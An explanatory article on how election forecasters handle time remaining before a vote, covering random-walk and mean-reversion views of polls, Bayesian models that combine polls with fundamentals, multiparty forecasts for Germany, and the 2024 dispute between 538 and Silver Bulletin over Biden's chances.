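It started highest in 2004, when a sitting president was running and voters already knew a lot about him. The practical effect was modest. The score's advantage over always guessing the more popular candidate grew by two to five percentage points.

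Kaplan and colleagues then looked at Democrats, Republicans and independents separately in 2004 and 2008. Within each group, the score generally became no better at predicting people's choices as the election approached. The improvement in the whole electorate must therefore have come mainly from party identification, as Democrats and Republicans came to support their own party's candidate. Independents in 2008 were the exception, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the recession and Barack Obama's race may have made their choices more predictable.

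This is good evidence that voters sort themselves in a predictable way over a campaign, but weaker evidence about the national margin. In each batch, the model also estimates a constant, which captures any general shift towards one candidate. If a scandal moved every kind of voter towards the Democrat by a similar amount, the constant would change but the coefficient could stay the same. The national margin could therefore follow a random walk while individual voters became steadily more predictable.

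This sorting changes the margin only if one side has more voters to win back than the other. Suppose 45% of voters are Democrats, 45% are Republicans, and the other 10% split evenly. After a successful Democratic convention, 95% of Democrats but only 80% of Republicans support their own party's candidate, and the rest support the opponent. The Democrat then leads by 13.5 points. If both parties reach 92% loyalty by November, the race is tied. But if loyalty had been 85% in both parties in the summer, the race would already have been tied, and the rise to 92% wouldn't have changed the margin.

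### The case for the random walk

In October 2010 Nate Silver wrote that, in races with lots of polling, "the most robust assumption is usually that polling is essentially a random walk". He was arguing against the idea that a candidate who has been gaining has momentum and will probably keep gaining. According to The Democratic Strategist's *Not-So-Big Mo'* (2010), he examined every US Senate general election since 1998 and found no clear relationship between gains in one period and gains in the next. Silver's *In Polls, Romney's Momentum Seems to Have Stopped* (2012) added that a candidate who gained one month might even be more likely to lose ground the next.

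The economist Justin Wolfers thought the test was unfair. Suppose a race is tied for three months, but by chance the second month's polls put one candidate three points ahead. The polls will show a gain of three points followed by a loss of three, although opinion hasn't changed. Brookings' *Detecting Political Momentum Is Harder Than You Think* (2010), which sets out his objection, shows that the same problem can hide an obvious trend in unemployment figures. Wolfers suggested comparing changes that don't share a month's polls. He guessed that this would reveal momentum, but he didn't have Silver's data to check.

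Noise in the polls can make a random walk look like mean reversion, and it can hide momentum. The distortion can be large. Suppose opinion follows a random walk with s = 0.3, so a month's drift has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If each month's polling average has an independent error of one point, successive monthly changes in the average will have a correlation of −0.21. If the error is three points, which is plausible for a Senate race with few polls, the correlation will be −0.43.

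Gelman replied to Silver in the Washington Monthly in 2012 that polls are not like stock prices. If investors expect a share to be worth less in November, they sell it now and the price falls. But a voter who will probably return to the Republicans by November can still tell a pollster in July that they support the Democrat, so a forecaster can sometimes predict which way the polls will move. Gelman wrote that informed experts were pretty sure Bush would win in 1988 even when Dukakis was ten points ahead, and called that lead "effectively unsustainable" under that year's conditions.

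They disagreed less than this suggests. According to The Democratic Strategist, Silver accepted that many races tighten towards their usual partisan balance as voters start to pay attention, which is a form of mean reversion. Good Authority's *Explaining mean reversion of election forecasts* (2012) reports that by September 2012 his forecasts combined polls with fundamentals, and that the economist Brad DeLong saw "a huge amount of mean reversion" in them.

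### Bounces and bumps

Gelman repeated his criticism in Good Authority's *Every latest shift in the polls is news. But it shouldn’t be* (May 2016). His example was a Reuters/Ipsos tracking poll that had Hillary Clinton 15 points ahead of Donald Trump on 9 March, two points behind on 20 March and 15 ahead again on 29 March. Opinion almost certainly didn't move like that. But the example shows only that an unusual poll will probably be followed by a more ordinary one, which would also be true if opinion followed a random walk.

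Erikson and Wlezien made this distinction three weeks later in Good Authority's *How to read the election polls* (2016). They agreed with Gelman about individual polls but with Silver about polling averages, which they said roughly follow a random walk. They divided changes in opinion into "bounces", which fade before election day, and "bumps", which last. The bumps add up to a moving equilibrium that opinion keeps returning to and that follows a random walk.

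In symbols, the current margin is L + x, where L is the level and x is the temporary part. If the level moves by daily steps with a standard deviation of u, and the temporary shocks have a standard deviation of v:

expected final margin = L + rʰ × x

variance of drift = u²h + v² × (1 − r²ʰ) / (1 − r²)

Suppose one point of the candidate's three-point polling lead is lasting and the other two are a convention bounce with a half-life of 14 days. After 100 days the bounce is almost gone, so the expected final margin is one point. If u is 0.2 and v is 0.22, the total daily movement is still about 0.3 points. Drift then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the candidate has a 59% chance of winning, between the 50% and 73% given by the simpler models.

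A forecaster using this model has to decide how much of a recent gain will last, and the polls alone may not show this until weeks later. The timing of a gain can help, since gains just after a convention have usually been temporary. But the reason for a gain can be ambiguous. Clinton's position weakened in the spring of 2016, probably because Republicans were uniting behind Trump. Erikson and Wlezien saw her decline as a probable shift in the moving equilibrium. Under Gelman and King's theory, it would be a return to a predictable level, since Republicans usually do unite behind their nominee.

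### Why past elections don't settle it

Erikson and Wlezien's main evidence for the random walk is that, in presidential polls from 1952 to 2008, the change in one month had exactly zero correlation with the change in the next. However, mean reversion would produce only a small negative correlation, about −0.17 with a half-life of 50 days and about −0.06 with a half-life of 150 days.

Those polls cover 15 elections. If each provides ten pairs of successive monthly changes, there are 150 pairs, and the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.16 to 0.16. This sample is barely large enough to rule out a half-life of 50 days and far too small to rule out one of 150. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.06 would require roughly 1,900 pairs, or nearly 200 elections. More frequent polls within each campaign would help less than one would expect from their number, because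 noise hides most day-to-day changes.

Early polling leads tend to shrink, which is stronger evidence against a pure random walk, under which they should on average carry over in full. Candidates have typically kept less than 40% of the lead they held in polls 200 days before the vote. But very different kinds of mean reversion can produce the same figure. Opinion might return slowly, with a half-life of 150 days, to a level that is the same in every election. Or it might return quickly, with a half-life of 50 days, to a level that differs between elections. In the second case, candidates will also keep 40% of their lead on average if differences in that level account for 36% of the variation in early polls.

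The two versions lead to different forecasts. Suppose a candidate is ten points ahead with 200 days to go. If opinion returns slowly to a tie in every election, the expected final margin is four points. If it returns quickly to a level specific to each election, the expected margin is about eight points when that level is eight and less than one point when it is zero. In the second case, even a rough estimate of the level from fundamentals is useful. A later section explains how forecasters combine that estimate with the polls.

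### An epidemic model of voters

*How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* takes a different approach, adapting a model of how diseases spread. It divides each state's voters into Democrats, Republicans and undecided. Undecided voters "catch" a preference from people who already have one, and committed voters sometimes "recover" and become undecided again. For the Democrats in a single state, leaving out the influence of other states:

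daily change in D = β × U × D − γ × D

D is the share of voters supporting the Democrat and U is the undecided share. β is the rate at which contact with Democrats wins over undecided voters, and γ is the rate at which Democrats become undecided.

Suppose each party has 45%, with 10% undecided, and β is 0.02 for both parties. If γ is 0.001 for the Democrats, they gain 0.045 points on the first day. If γ is 0.002 for the Republicans, their gains and losses cancel out that day. As the Democrats win over undecided voters, fewer are left to convert, so the Republicans start to shrink. The Democrats would stop growing if the undecided share fell to 5%.

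The full model also lets committed voters influence undecided ones in other states, and groups each party's safe states together. The researchers averaged the polls over 30-day periods from January onwards and chose the rates that best reproduced those averages. They then added random noise and ran the model 10,000 times.

Because the fitted rates stay fixed, a candidate who has been gaining may keep gaining until few undecided voters are left. This is closer to momentum than to a random walk or a return to a fixed level, and Silver's Senate data gave little support for momentum. The simulations also start on 1 January whatever the date of the forecast, so the noise builds up over the same ten months or so. A later forecast has more polls to fit, but the model doesn't reduce the noise to reflect the shorter time left.

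The forecasts generally improved between July and November, but their accuracy varied a lot between elections. A month before the vote, the average error in the margin in swing states was 2.2 points in both 2004 and 2012, 4.3 in 2020, 5.4 in 2016 and 6.4 in 2008. The three smallest errors came in years when a sitting president was running, which fits the idea that opinion settles earlier when voters know a candidate well. With only five elections, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

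When the researchers adjusted each poll for its pollster's average error in earlier elections, the error in 2020 swing states fell by about 1.8 points, averaged over the monthly forecasts. This left it 0.64 points lower than FiveThirtyEight's on the same dates. But the same adjustment made the forecasts for the 2014 Senate races almost two points worse. The researchers compared their forecasts with FiveThirtyEight's rather than with a plain average of recent polls, so it is unclear whether the epidemic equations improve on assuming that opinion will stay where it is.

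## Models that work backwards from election day

Suppose a candidate is three points ahead in the polls, but the fundamentals predict a one-point defeat. A forecaster who believes in mean reversion must decide how quickly opinion reverts before combining the two, and there have been too few elections to show that. Another approach combines them without estimating that speed. It keeps the random walk but treats the fundamentals as an uncertain prediction of the result, then runs the walk backwards from election day to the latest polls.

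Aaron Strauss proposed this "reverse random walk" in a 2007 Princeton working paper on forecasting presidential results in the states. Linzer (2013) built a similar idea into a complete forecasting model in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*. The Economist's 2020 US forecast and a series of German forecasts build on that model.

### Starting from the result

The method has four steps:

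1. Predict the final margin from the fundamentals, with a standard deviation. Statisticians call this a prior, because it comes before the polls.
2. Assume that the margin one day before the election differs from the final margin by a small random step, the margin two days before by another step, and so on back to the present.
3. Assume that each poll shows the margin on its own day plus polling error.
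4. Work out how likely each final margin is, given both the prior and the polls.

A random walk has the same kind of steps in either direction, so a model can run it backwards from election day even though opinion moves forwards in time. Stoetzer, Neunhoeffer and colleagues (2018) note in *Forecasting Elections in Multiparty Systems* that the forward and backward versions are mathematically equivalent. The backward version needs a prior for support on election day, which is what the fundamentals predict, whereas the forward version needs one for support at the start of the campaign.

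The prior also helps project opinion between the last poll and the vote. A plain random walk uses only the polls, so it carries the current estimate forward unchanged. Adding a prior for election day makes the expected path a straight line from current opinion to the election-day forecast.

Suppose there are 100 days left. The fundamentals predict a margin of −1 with a standard deviation of five points, the polling lead is three, daily drift is 0.3 points and the shared polling error is four. The polls and the fundamentals are then four points apart. The fundamentals may be wrong (a variance of 25), the polls may be wrong (16), or opinion may move before the vote (9). The model divides the four points among these explanations in proportion to their variances:

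- 2.0 points to error in the fundamentals, so the expected final margin is −1 + 2 = 1
- 1.3 points to polling error, so the candidate is really ahead by about 1.7 today
- 0.7 points to drift between now and election day, which takes the margin from 1.7 down to 1

The candidate should therefore expect to lose a little support. This expected decline comes from separate evidence about where opinion will end up. It resembles mean reversion, but nothing in the model pulls voters back to a particular level.

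### The weight on the polls

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let L be the margin that the fundamentals predict and p the standard deviation of that prediction. As before, m is the polling lead, b the shared polling error, s the daily drift and h the number of days left.

The polling lead differs from the final margin because of polling error and drift, so as a prediction of the result it has a variance of b² + s²h. The prediction from the fundamentals has a variance of p². If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each by its precision, as when pooling two polls:

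weight on the polls = [1 / (b² + s²h)] / [1 / p² + 1 / (b² + s²h)]

Multiplying the top and bottom by p² × (b² + s²h) simplifies this to:

w = p² / (p² + b² + s²h)

The forecast is then:

expected final margin = L + w × (m − L)

variance of the final margin = (1 − w) × p²

This is the same update as in the filter for current opinion, with the fundamentals as the old estimate and w in place of K.

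If the polling lead stays at three points all year, the numbers above give these results:

| Days left | Weight on the polls | Expected final margin | Standard deviation | Win probability | Win probability from polls alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42% | 0.7 | 3.8 | 57% | 70% |
| 100 | 50% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 61% | 73% |
| 30 | 57% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 65% | 76% |
| 1 | 61% | 1.4 | 3.1 | 68% | 77% |

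The fundamentals still have 39% of the weight on the eve of the vote, even though there is almost no time left for drift and polls from the last week should reflect the economy and everything else voters care about. This is because the polls can all be wrong together, and the fundamentals are evidence about whether they are. If b were zero, the polls would have over 99% of the weight.

The choice of p affects the candidate's chance more than the time left before the vote does. If the forecaster gave the fundamentals a standard deviation of three points instead of five, the candidate's chance on the eve of the election would be 57%. With a standard deviation of ten points, it would be 74%.

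The drift matters most early in the campaign. Lock and Gelman (2010), in *Bayesian Combination of State Polls and Election Forecasts*, estimated it from Gallup polls for the presidential elections of 1952 to 2004. They measured how far each month's polls were from the result and subtracted the variance expected from sampling. The remaining variance grew roughly linearly with the time left before the election, as it should under a random walk, by 0.0008 a month with vote share measured from 0 to 1. This gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points of vote share one month before the election and 8.6 points in February. The daily change in the margin between the candidates has a standard deviation of about one point.

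If s is 1 instead of 0.3, the polls get only 10% of the weight 200 days before the election, and the candidate who leads them by three points has a 45% chance of winning. Whether this candidate is a slight favourite or a slight underdog in April therefore depends on whether the forecaster thinks modern campaigns are steadier than those of the last century.

Lock and Gelman concluded that February polls contain almost no information about the national vote in November. Polls taken that early are more useful for comparing states, because a state's position relative to the country drifts less than the national vote does. Its monthly variance is 0.0002, a quarter of the national figure. In February 2008, SurveyUSA polled nearly 600 voters in each state. To estimate a typical state's relative position, Lock and Gelman gave that poll about 40% of the weight and the state's 2004 result the other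 60%. They forecast the national vote separately.

### Linzer's model of the states

Linzer also separated national from state opinion, but used every state poll as it came out. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of a candidate's share divided by the opponent's share. A 50% share has log-odds of zero, and near 50% a change of 0.04 is about one point of share. Working in log-odds keeps every share between 0% and 100%. For the Democrat in state i on day j:

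log-odds of support = β(i, j) + δ(j)

β is the state's own component, and δ is a national component that is the same in every state. Both follow random walks backwards from election day:

β(i, j) = β(i, j + 1) + random step

δ(j) = δ(j + 1) + random step

The national component, δ, is zero on election day by definition, so β on that day is the forecast for the state. Linzer centres the prior for that β on the prediction from the fundamentals. Before then, δ measures how far the Democrat is running above or below the forecast across the country. If δ is negative, the model projects that the Democrat will recover by election day.

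The national component lets the model use polls from one state to estimate opinion in another. In 2008, pollsters surveyed Florida and Ohio 113 times each, but surveyed Indiana only six times between May and August. When Barack Obama's support dipped in other states around the Republican convention, the model lowered its estimate for Indiana too. Linzer found that most of the movement in state opinion that year was national.

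For the prior, Linzer used the political scientist Alan Abramowitz's "time for change" model, which predicts the national vote from second-quarter economic growth, the president's June approval rating, and whether the president's party has held office for two terms or more. It predicted that Obama would win 54.3% of the two-party vote, 5.5 points more than John Kerry won in 2004. Linzer therefore added 5.5 points to Kerry's share in each state, with a six-point adjustment for candidates' home states. An earlier version, using first-quarter growth and March approval, predicted 56.8% for Obama.

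### The test on 2008

Linzer tested the model on a past election for which firms had published 1,731 state polls. The first forecast used only the polls available 16 weeks before election day, and each later forecast moved that cutoff forward by two weeks.

The time-for-change predictions missed the states' vote shares by an average of 2.6 points and picked the wrong winner in four states. By election day, adding the polls had cut the average error to 1.4 points, and the model picked the wrong winner only in Indiana, which Obama won with 50.5% of the two-party vote. Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks. Two months before the vote, the model gave Obama a near-certain chance of winning, and its electoral vote forecast was within six votes of the result. Political scientists' forecasts published at about that time ranged from a 72% chance for Obama to an 83% chance for his opponent,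 John McCain.

Linzer also tried a cruder prior, each state's average Democratic share in the previous four elections. It missed by 4.2 points on its own, but with the polls added, the forecast's average error on election day was also 1.4 points. By then the competitive states had so many polls that the prior hardly mattered.

This was a favourable test, though, because Linzer knew the result and used it to check how much confidence in the prior gave intervals of a sensible width. The forecast from fundamentals also happened to be very accurate that year, with the later prediction 0.6 points above Obama's actual share of 53.7%.

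The model relied on the fundamentals more than is apparent from its equations. Linzer's setting for the later prior gives each state a standard deviation of about 5.6 points of vote share. Because the prior treats errors as independent from state to state, the standard deviation of the average over 50 states of equal size is only 5.6/√50 = 0.8 points, which is far too small for a national prediction based on 15 elections.

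Suppose national opinion drifts by 0.2 points of share a day and there are enough polls to ignore sampling error. With 60 days left, a model that treats the states' errors as independent would give the polls only about a fifth of the weight in the national forecast. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, the polls would get nearly nine tenths. The assumption of independence may explain why the forecasts barely moved when Obama gained across the country a month before the 2008 vote. That stability looked like a strength at the time, but it would have been a serious flaw in a year with a bad prior.

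### Polls that are wrong together

Linzer also assumed that polls were right on average. The model treated each poll as a random sample and left out house effects, because more than 150 organizations had published state polls and half of them had published only one or two. Linzer expected their biases to cancel out, and saw no sign of a general bias in 2008. This sets b to zero in the weighting formula.

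Linzer's model made very precise late forecasts. On election day, its 90% interval for Obama's share in Florida ran from 50.1% to 51.9%, which implies a standard deviation of about half a point. The result was 51.4%. Across all the states, though, the 90% intervals from the last two weeks contained fewer than 80% of the results. Linzer attributed this mainly to safe states with few polls, where the misses had little practical effect.

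In 2016 the polls were wrong in the same direction in states that decided the election, including Wisconsin and Michigan, where Linzer's site had Hillary Clinton well ahead. More polls would not have helped, because a model that assumes b is zero produces a more confident forecast with each extra poll.

Some forecasters had already seen the problem. Kremp, Gelman's collaborator that year, had published an extended version of Linzer's model online as pakremp (2016). It gave the states' priors a correlation of 0.5, adjusted for house effects, and added an error term shared by all the polls in a state, with a correlation of 0.7 between states.

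The structure was right, but the error term was too small. Its standard deviation was about one point of vote share, so Kremp was assuming a 95% chance that the polls in a state were within two points of the truth. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts that year missed the margin by 6.6 points in Iowa, 6.2 in Ohio and 6.0 in Wisconsin (Fortune, 2020), or about three points of vote share in each state. Late drift may explain part of those misses, but Kremp's assumptions made errors of that size much too unlikely.

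The polls had Clinton ahead, but the prior, which came from the time-for-change model, gave her 48.6% of the two-party vote. She received about 51%. With five days left, Kremp's forecast moved her estimated share only part of the way from the polls towards the prior. A larger polling error term would have moved it further and made the forecast less certain.

### The Economist's model of 2020

Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris rebuilt Linzer's model for The Economist's 2020 forecast. According to slides by Morris (2020), in *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, the model first predicts the national vote from the fundamentals, then turns that prediction into a prior for each state, and finally adds the polls. The model combined eight economic variables into a single index of growth, so the forecast didn't depend on one figure such as GDP.

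Linzer's model had one national component that shifted every state equally and state components that moved independently. Heidemanns and colleagues instead gave each state its own random walk and correlated the steps, more strongly for more similar states. A run of good polls for Joe Biden in Wisconsin would therefore raise the estimate for Michigan more than the one for Alabama. Later evidence supports this change, since in 2024 Chernov and colleagues needed two common factors rather than one to account for most of the movement in state preferences.

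They also added terms for polling error. In the published version, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, the equation for a state poll has this form:

log-odds in the poll = opinion in the state that day + adjustments for how the pollster works + the poll's own noise + polling error in that state

The model adjusts for house effects, for whether the pollster used the phone or the internet, and for whether the poll covered likely voters or all adults. Its last term is the shared polling error, which keeps some weight on the fundamentals until election day, however many polls come out.

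The model also adjusted for differential nonresponse, which occurs when one side's supporters become less likely to answer polls. Some pollsters weight their samples by party or past vote, and their results should move less when this happens. The model estimated the bias from the gap between these polls and the others, and let it change over time. If a candidate fell by five points in the polls without this weighting and by two points in those with it, the model would count much of the three-point difference as a change in who was answering.

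When Heidemanns and colleagues applied the model to the 2016 polls, it still overestimated Clinton's support in key midwestern states such as Michigan. An error term makes a forecast less certain but doesn't indicate which way the polls are wrong.

The same thing happened in 2020. According to Gelman, the model forecast 54% of the two-party vote for Biden in Michigan and Wisconsin, but he got 51% in each, and the errors were similar in Florida, North Carolina and other swing states. Fortune reports that FiveThirtyEight's three largest misses among the battleground states were again in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin.

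Most state results fell inside The Economist's 95% intervals. Gelman and Morris (2020), in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, attribute this to luck. If Biden had done slightly better, all 50 results would have been inside, and if he had done slightly worse, many would have been outside. Because the states' errors are so closely linked, the 50 results provide much less evidence about the forecast than 50 independent tests would.

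The day after the election, *post election post* (2020), on Gelman's blog, listed changes that would have brought the odds closer to even. These included widening the uncertainty and shifting the forecast towards the Republicans, on the theory that the polls would be wrong in the same way as in 2016. The post acknowledges that it may have been a mistake to build the model on the assumption that pollsters had fixed those problems. A shift would have helped in 2020, but errors shared across polls don't always favour the same party, so forecasters can't safely assume that the last error will repeat.

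### Fundamentals that change before the vote

Under this formula, the standard deviation of the final margin can't exceed p, the standard deviation of the election-day prior, however far away the election is. In a plain random walk, it keeps growing as the horizon grows. If p is too small, the forecast will be overconfident for months.

This was a concern in 2020, when the model already gave Biden a chance of about 85% in June, largely because the economy was weak and Trump was unpopular. Both could change before November. In a September 2020 article, Gelman and colleagues, including Morris, admitted that the model based each day's prediction on that day's fundamentals, without forecasting what they would be on election day. They called this a flaw and expected that a full model, which allowed for such changes, would have been less confident of a Biden victory in the early months.

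Suppose the fundamentals in June predict 54% of the vote for Biden, with a standard deviation of three points, and he needs 51.7% to win the Electoral College. Without any polls, his chance of winning is 78%. If changes in the economy and in Trump's approval could also shift the prediction by November, with a standard deviation of three points, the total standard deviation becomes √(9 + 9) = 4.2 points and Biden's chance falls to 71%.

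The remedy is to make p depend on the horizon too, so that p shrinks as the final economic figures and approval ratings come in. Forecasters would have to estimate how much these figures and ratings usually change over a campaign. FiveThirtyEight also had trouble with changing fundamentals, according to *some challenges with existing election forecasting methods*.

Heidemanns and colleagues deliberately left out other possibilities, including a candidate's death and a new wave of Covid in late October. They also forecast how people intended to vote, without accounting for postal ballots that officials would reject or receive too late. The published odds therefore applied only if nothing of that kind decided the election.

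### More than two parties

In a two-party race, one number describes the state of opinion. Germany has had six or more serious parties in recent elections, and their shares must add up to 100%. If each share followed its own random walk, the total would drift away from 100% and a small party's share could fall below zero.

Stoetzer and colleagues avoid this by modelling ratios. They divide each party's share by that of one reference party and take the logarithm, and these log-ratios follow the backward random walk. Suppose three parties have 50%, 30% and 20%, with the third as the reference. The log-ratios of the first two are log(50/20) = 0.92 and log(30/20) = 0.41. If the first log-ratio rises by 0.1 and the second stays the same, the shares become about 52.5%, 28.5% and 19%. They still add up to 100%, and the second and third parties have lost support in proportion to their size. The steps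 of the random walk can also be correlated, so that some parties tend to rise or fall together.

The prior comes from a regression on past German elections. Its predictors are a party's previous result, its support in polls 230 to 200 days before the vote, and whether it holds the chancellorship. The early polls are used here like fundamentals, to predict the result long before election day. They aren't fundamentals themselves, because they measure how people intend to vote.

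Two days before the German election of September 2017, the model gave these forecasts. Each interval had a five-in-six chance of containing the result.

| Party | Forecast (%) | Five-in-six interval (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 36.2 | 30.7–41.5 | 32.9 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 22.1 | 19.8–24.2 | 20.5 |
| AfD (far right) | 9.8 | 7.4–12.5 | 12.6 |
| FDP (pro-business) | 9.2 | 7.2–11.4 | 10.7 |
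| Left Party | 9.2 | 7.2–11.4 | 9.2 |
| Greens | 7.8 | 5.9–9.6 | 8.9 |
| Others | 5.7 | 3.8–7.8 | 5.0 |

Only the AfD's result fell outside its interval, by a tenth of a point. The typical error was 1.9 points.

The prior made some forecasts more accurate and others less. Between 116 and 36 days before the vote, it pulled the CDU/CSU forecast away from the polls and closer to the result. The SPD was losing a lot of support over the same period, and the model's forecast reflected the drop later than the polls did.

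Winning is also harder to define with several parties, because a government usually needs a coalition. The model therefore simulates thousands of possible results, removes parties that miss the threshold for seats (normally 5% of the vote), and counts how often each coalition has a majority. In 2017 the CDU/CSU and SPD had a majority in more than 99% of simulations, and the CDU/CSU, Greens and FDP in 96%. No other plausible coalition had a reasonable chance.

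When Stoetzer and colleagues tried the model on earlier elections, it was overconfident, like Linzer's, because current polls contain no information about the error they share. The researchers added an error to each party's forecast and based its size on past misses. The 95% intervals then contained 94% of the results from the last four German elections, although four elections are a small test.

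Adding the polls' shared error to a finished forecast gives different odds from including it when weighting the polls. For the candidate with a three-point polling lead and a prior of −1, combining the polls and the prior as though the polls had no shared error gives the polls nearly all the weight on the eve of the election. Adding a four-point error afterwards gives a 77% chance of winning. Including the error from the start gives 68%, because the forecaster then relies less on the polls and more on the fundamentals.

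The team used the model again for the early German election of 23 February 2025. On 30 January it forecast 29.2% for the CDU/CSU, 20.4% for the AfD, 16.2% for the SPD and 13.3% for the Greens. The parties got 28.5%, 20.8%, 16.4% and 11.6%. The model gave the CDU/CSU and SPD a 73% chance of a joint majority, which they won.

It did much worse on the Left Party. It forecast 4.1% of the vote, with an interval reaching only to 5.3%, and put the party's chance of entering parliament at 13%, including the possibility of qualifying by winning at least three districts. The Left surged in the last weeks of the campaign and won 8.8%.

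This miss of 4.7 percentage points was not enormous in absolute terms. But a random walk in log-ratios makes movements of more than a small amount unlikely for small parties. On the log-ratio scale, the Left's rise from 4.1% to 8.8% was as large as a CDU/CSU rise from 29% to 48%. The assumption keeps small parties' support from falling below zero, but it can make a small party's sudden breakthrough look almost impossible.

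## How published forecasts handle the time remaining

The best-known public forecasts all combine a snapshot, drift, shared polling error and fundamentals. Forecasters differ in how much drift they allow for, how quickly they reduce the influence of the fundamentals, and whether they expect some movements in the polls to fade. Because of these choices, two forecasters with almost the same polling average in July 2024 put the sitting president's chance of re-election at 53% and 28%.

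### FiveThirtyEight's three versions of 2016

In 2016 FiveThirtyEight ran the same polls through three models. The "now-cast" and "polls-only" models had the same inputs, but the now-cast gave the odds as if the election were held that day (GeorgiaPol, 2016). The third model, "polls-plus", added economic data and an adjustment for convention bounces. Polls-only was the default, according to Brookings' *What do the models say about who will win in November*.

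On 25 July, the Monday after the Republican convention, the three versions disagreed about who was ahead. Washington Examiner's *Forecast* gives these figures:

| Version | Trump's chance | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Now-cast | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Polls-only | 46.2% | 53.7% |
| Polls-plus | 41.7% | 58.2% |

The time left can't explain why the now-cast and polls-only versions had different favourites, because allowing for more drift moves a favourite's chances towards 50% but never past it. The two versions must have used the polls differently. Silver (2016), in *Trump gets convention bounce, drawing polls to dead heat*, called the now-cast "super aggressive" and warned that it could overreact to small swings. In a week, the now-cast moved Trump from three points behind to one point ahead, while polls-only reacted less and still had Clinton narrowly in front.

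If opinion followed a pure random walk, there would be no reason to smooth the forecast more than the snapshot. A forecaster who does so is in effect assuming that sudden movements will partly reverse.

Polls-plus explicitly adjusted for the expected convention bounce. Recent conventions had moved the margin by three or four points on average, and Trump had gained about four, so his polls-plus odds rose only slightly. If the expected bounce is 3.5 points and a candidate gains only one, the adjustment lowers the candidate's odds even though their polls have improved. Silver described the adjustment as an educated guess, because some bounces between the 1970s and the 1990s had reached double digits. Clinton's lead had already fallen from six or seven points in June to about three before the convention, and the adjustment did not reverse that decline.

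Polls-plus was sometimes less favourable to Clinton than polls-only. When the models launched at the end of June, polls-only gave Trump a 19% chance and polls-plus gave him 26%, according to FiveThirtyEight's *Donald Trump has a 20 percent chance of becoming president*. Clinton was well ahead in the polls, and the economic data pulled the polls-plus forecast towards a closer race.

### The uncertainty index of 2020

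By 2020 the site published a single presidential forecast, which relied less on the fundamentals as election day approached. Its rule for drift was:

standard deviation of national drift = constant × cube root of days left × uncertainty index

If polls followed a random walk, drift would grow with the square root of the days left rather than the cube root. With 25 days left, the cube root leaves half the drift there was at 200 days, while the square root leaves about a third. The cube-root rule therefore keeps more of the early uncertainty until late in the campaign, then removes it quickly in the last days. It also makes uncertainty grow more slowly at long horizons, as mean reversion does.

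The index let two campaigns at the same horizon have different amounts of drift. It rose with:

- the number of undecided voters, and the number of undecided and third-party voters together
- the volatility of the national polling average
- the gap between the polls and the fundamentals
- disagreement among the economic indicators
- the amount of major news, which the site measured by counting full-width headlines in The New York Times

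The expected movement fell as political polarization and the number of national polls rose. Both are sensible reasons to adjust it, but the 18 presidential elections from 1948 to 2016 are far too few to show how much weight each deserves.

Silver left FiveThirtyEight in 2023 and kept the rights to its model, which he moved to his new site, Silver Bulletin. The site's *2024 presidential election model methodology update* describes the 2024 version as identical to the 2020 one with relatively few exceptions. ABC News, which owned FiveThirtyEight, kept the name, restyled it as 538, and hired G. Elliott Morris to build the replacement model that 538 used in 2024.

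### The dispute over Biden's chances

538 (2024) launched its forecast on 11 June with Joe Biden and Donald Trump tied. Trump led slightly in the polls, and the fundamentals favoured Biden. On 27 June Biden performed badly in the first debate, and over the next two weeks Trump's national polling lead grew by about two points. Biden's chance in the 538 forecast was 50% on the day of the debate, 46% on 5 July and 48% a few days later, according to a defence by Morris quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Polls Continue Trumpward Shift*. By 18 July it had risen to 53%, although Biden's polls had not recovered. Silver Bulletin gave Biden 28% that day, and The Economist gave Trump about 75%.

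The forecast had become part of the argument over whether Biden should stay in the race. Tani (2024) reported in *The only place Biden is winning* that Ron Klain, Biden's former chief of staff, posted a screenshot of it to mock the people who said Biden had no path to victory. But Morris wrote on 11 July that "even the bull case for Biden is pretty bearish".

Morris argued in the model's defence that a two-point swing in July need not mean a two-point swing in November. The model relied more on whichever evidence was more certain, and nobody could be very certain what the polls would show four months later. In DDHQ's *Biden's odds best since May in new 538 model*, Morris summed up the approach as "we are hedging our bets". When Morris reran the model with less uncertainty about the campaign, Trump's chances rose, and they rose further without the fundamentals. But the versions with less uncertainty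 had done worse when tested on past elections.

A source at ABC told Tani that polls had historically moved by seven or eight points on average between mid-July and the vote. If changes follow a normal curve, that implies a daily s of about 0.9, compared with about 0.3 in campaigns since 1996 and 0.6 in those since 1952. One likely reason for the higher figure is that Morris estimated the movement from state polls, which Silver objected to in Silver Bulletin's *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*. Many states have so few polls that their averages move even when opinion doesn't.

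Silver's main criticism was about the blend of polls and fundamentals. The two forecasters started from similar numbers:

| | Polls | Fundamentals | Forecast of the popular vote | Biden's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 538 | Trump +1.9 | Biden +3.3 | Biden +2.6 | 53% |
| Silver Bulletin | Trump +2.0 | Biden +2.5 | Trump +0.6 | 28% |

Silver gave the polls about 70% of the weight, while 538's inputs and forecast imply that it gave them only about 15%. With Silver's 70–30 blend of polls and fundamentals, 538's inputs would have put Trump ahead by 0.3 points, so the different estimates of the fundamentals accounted for very little of the gap between the two forecasts.

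Silver pointed out that 538's charts showed a wider error range for the fundamentals than for the polls. Under the usual rule for combining evidence, the polls should have had more weight, but 538 seemed to give more to the fundamentals. Silver thought the model might have a bug.

Andrew Gelman attributed the disagreement largely to how far the polls might still swing. In *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, he also noted that Silver and Morris had switched sides since 2020. In August of that year, when Silver ran FiveThirtyEight, its 95% interval for the margin in Florida was 32 points wide, while the interval from The Economist's model, which Morris had helped build, was 22. In July 2024, Silver criticized FiveThirtyEight, where Morris then worked, for an interval of 35 points in Pennsylvania. Gelman wondered whether working for FiveThirtyEight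 made forecasters more cautious.

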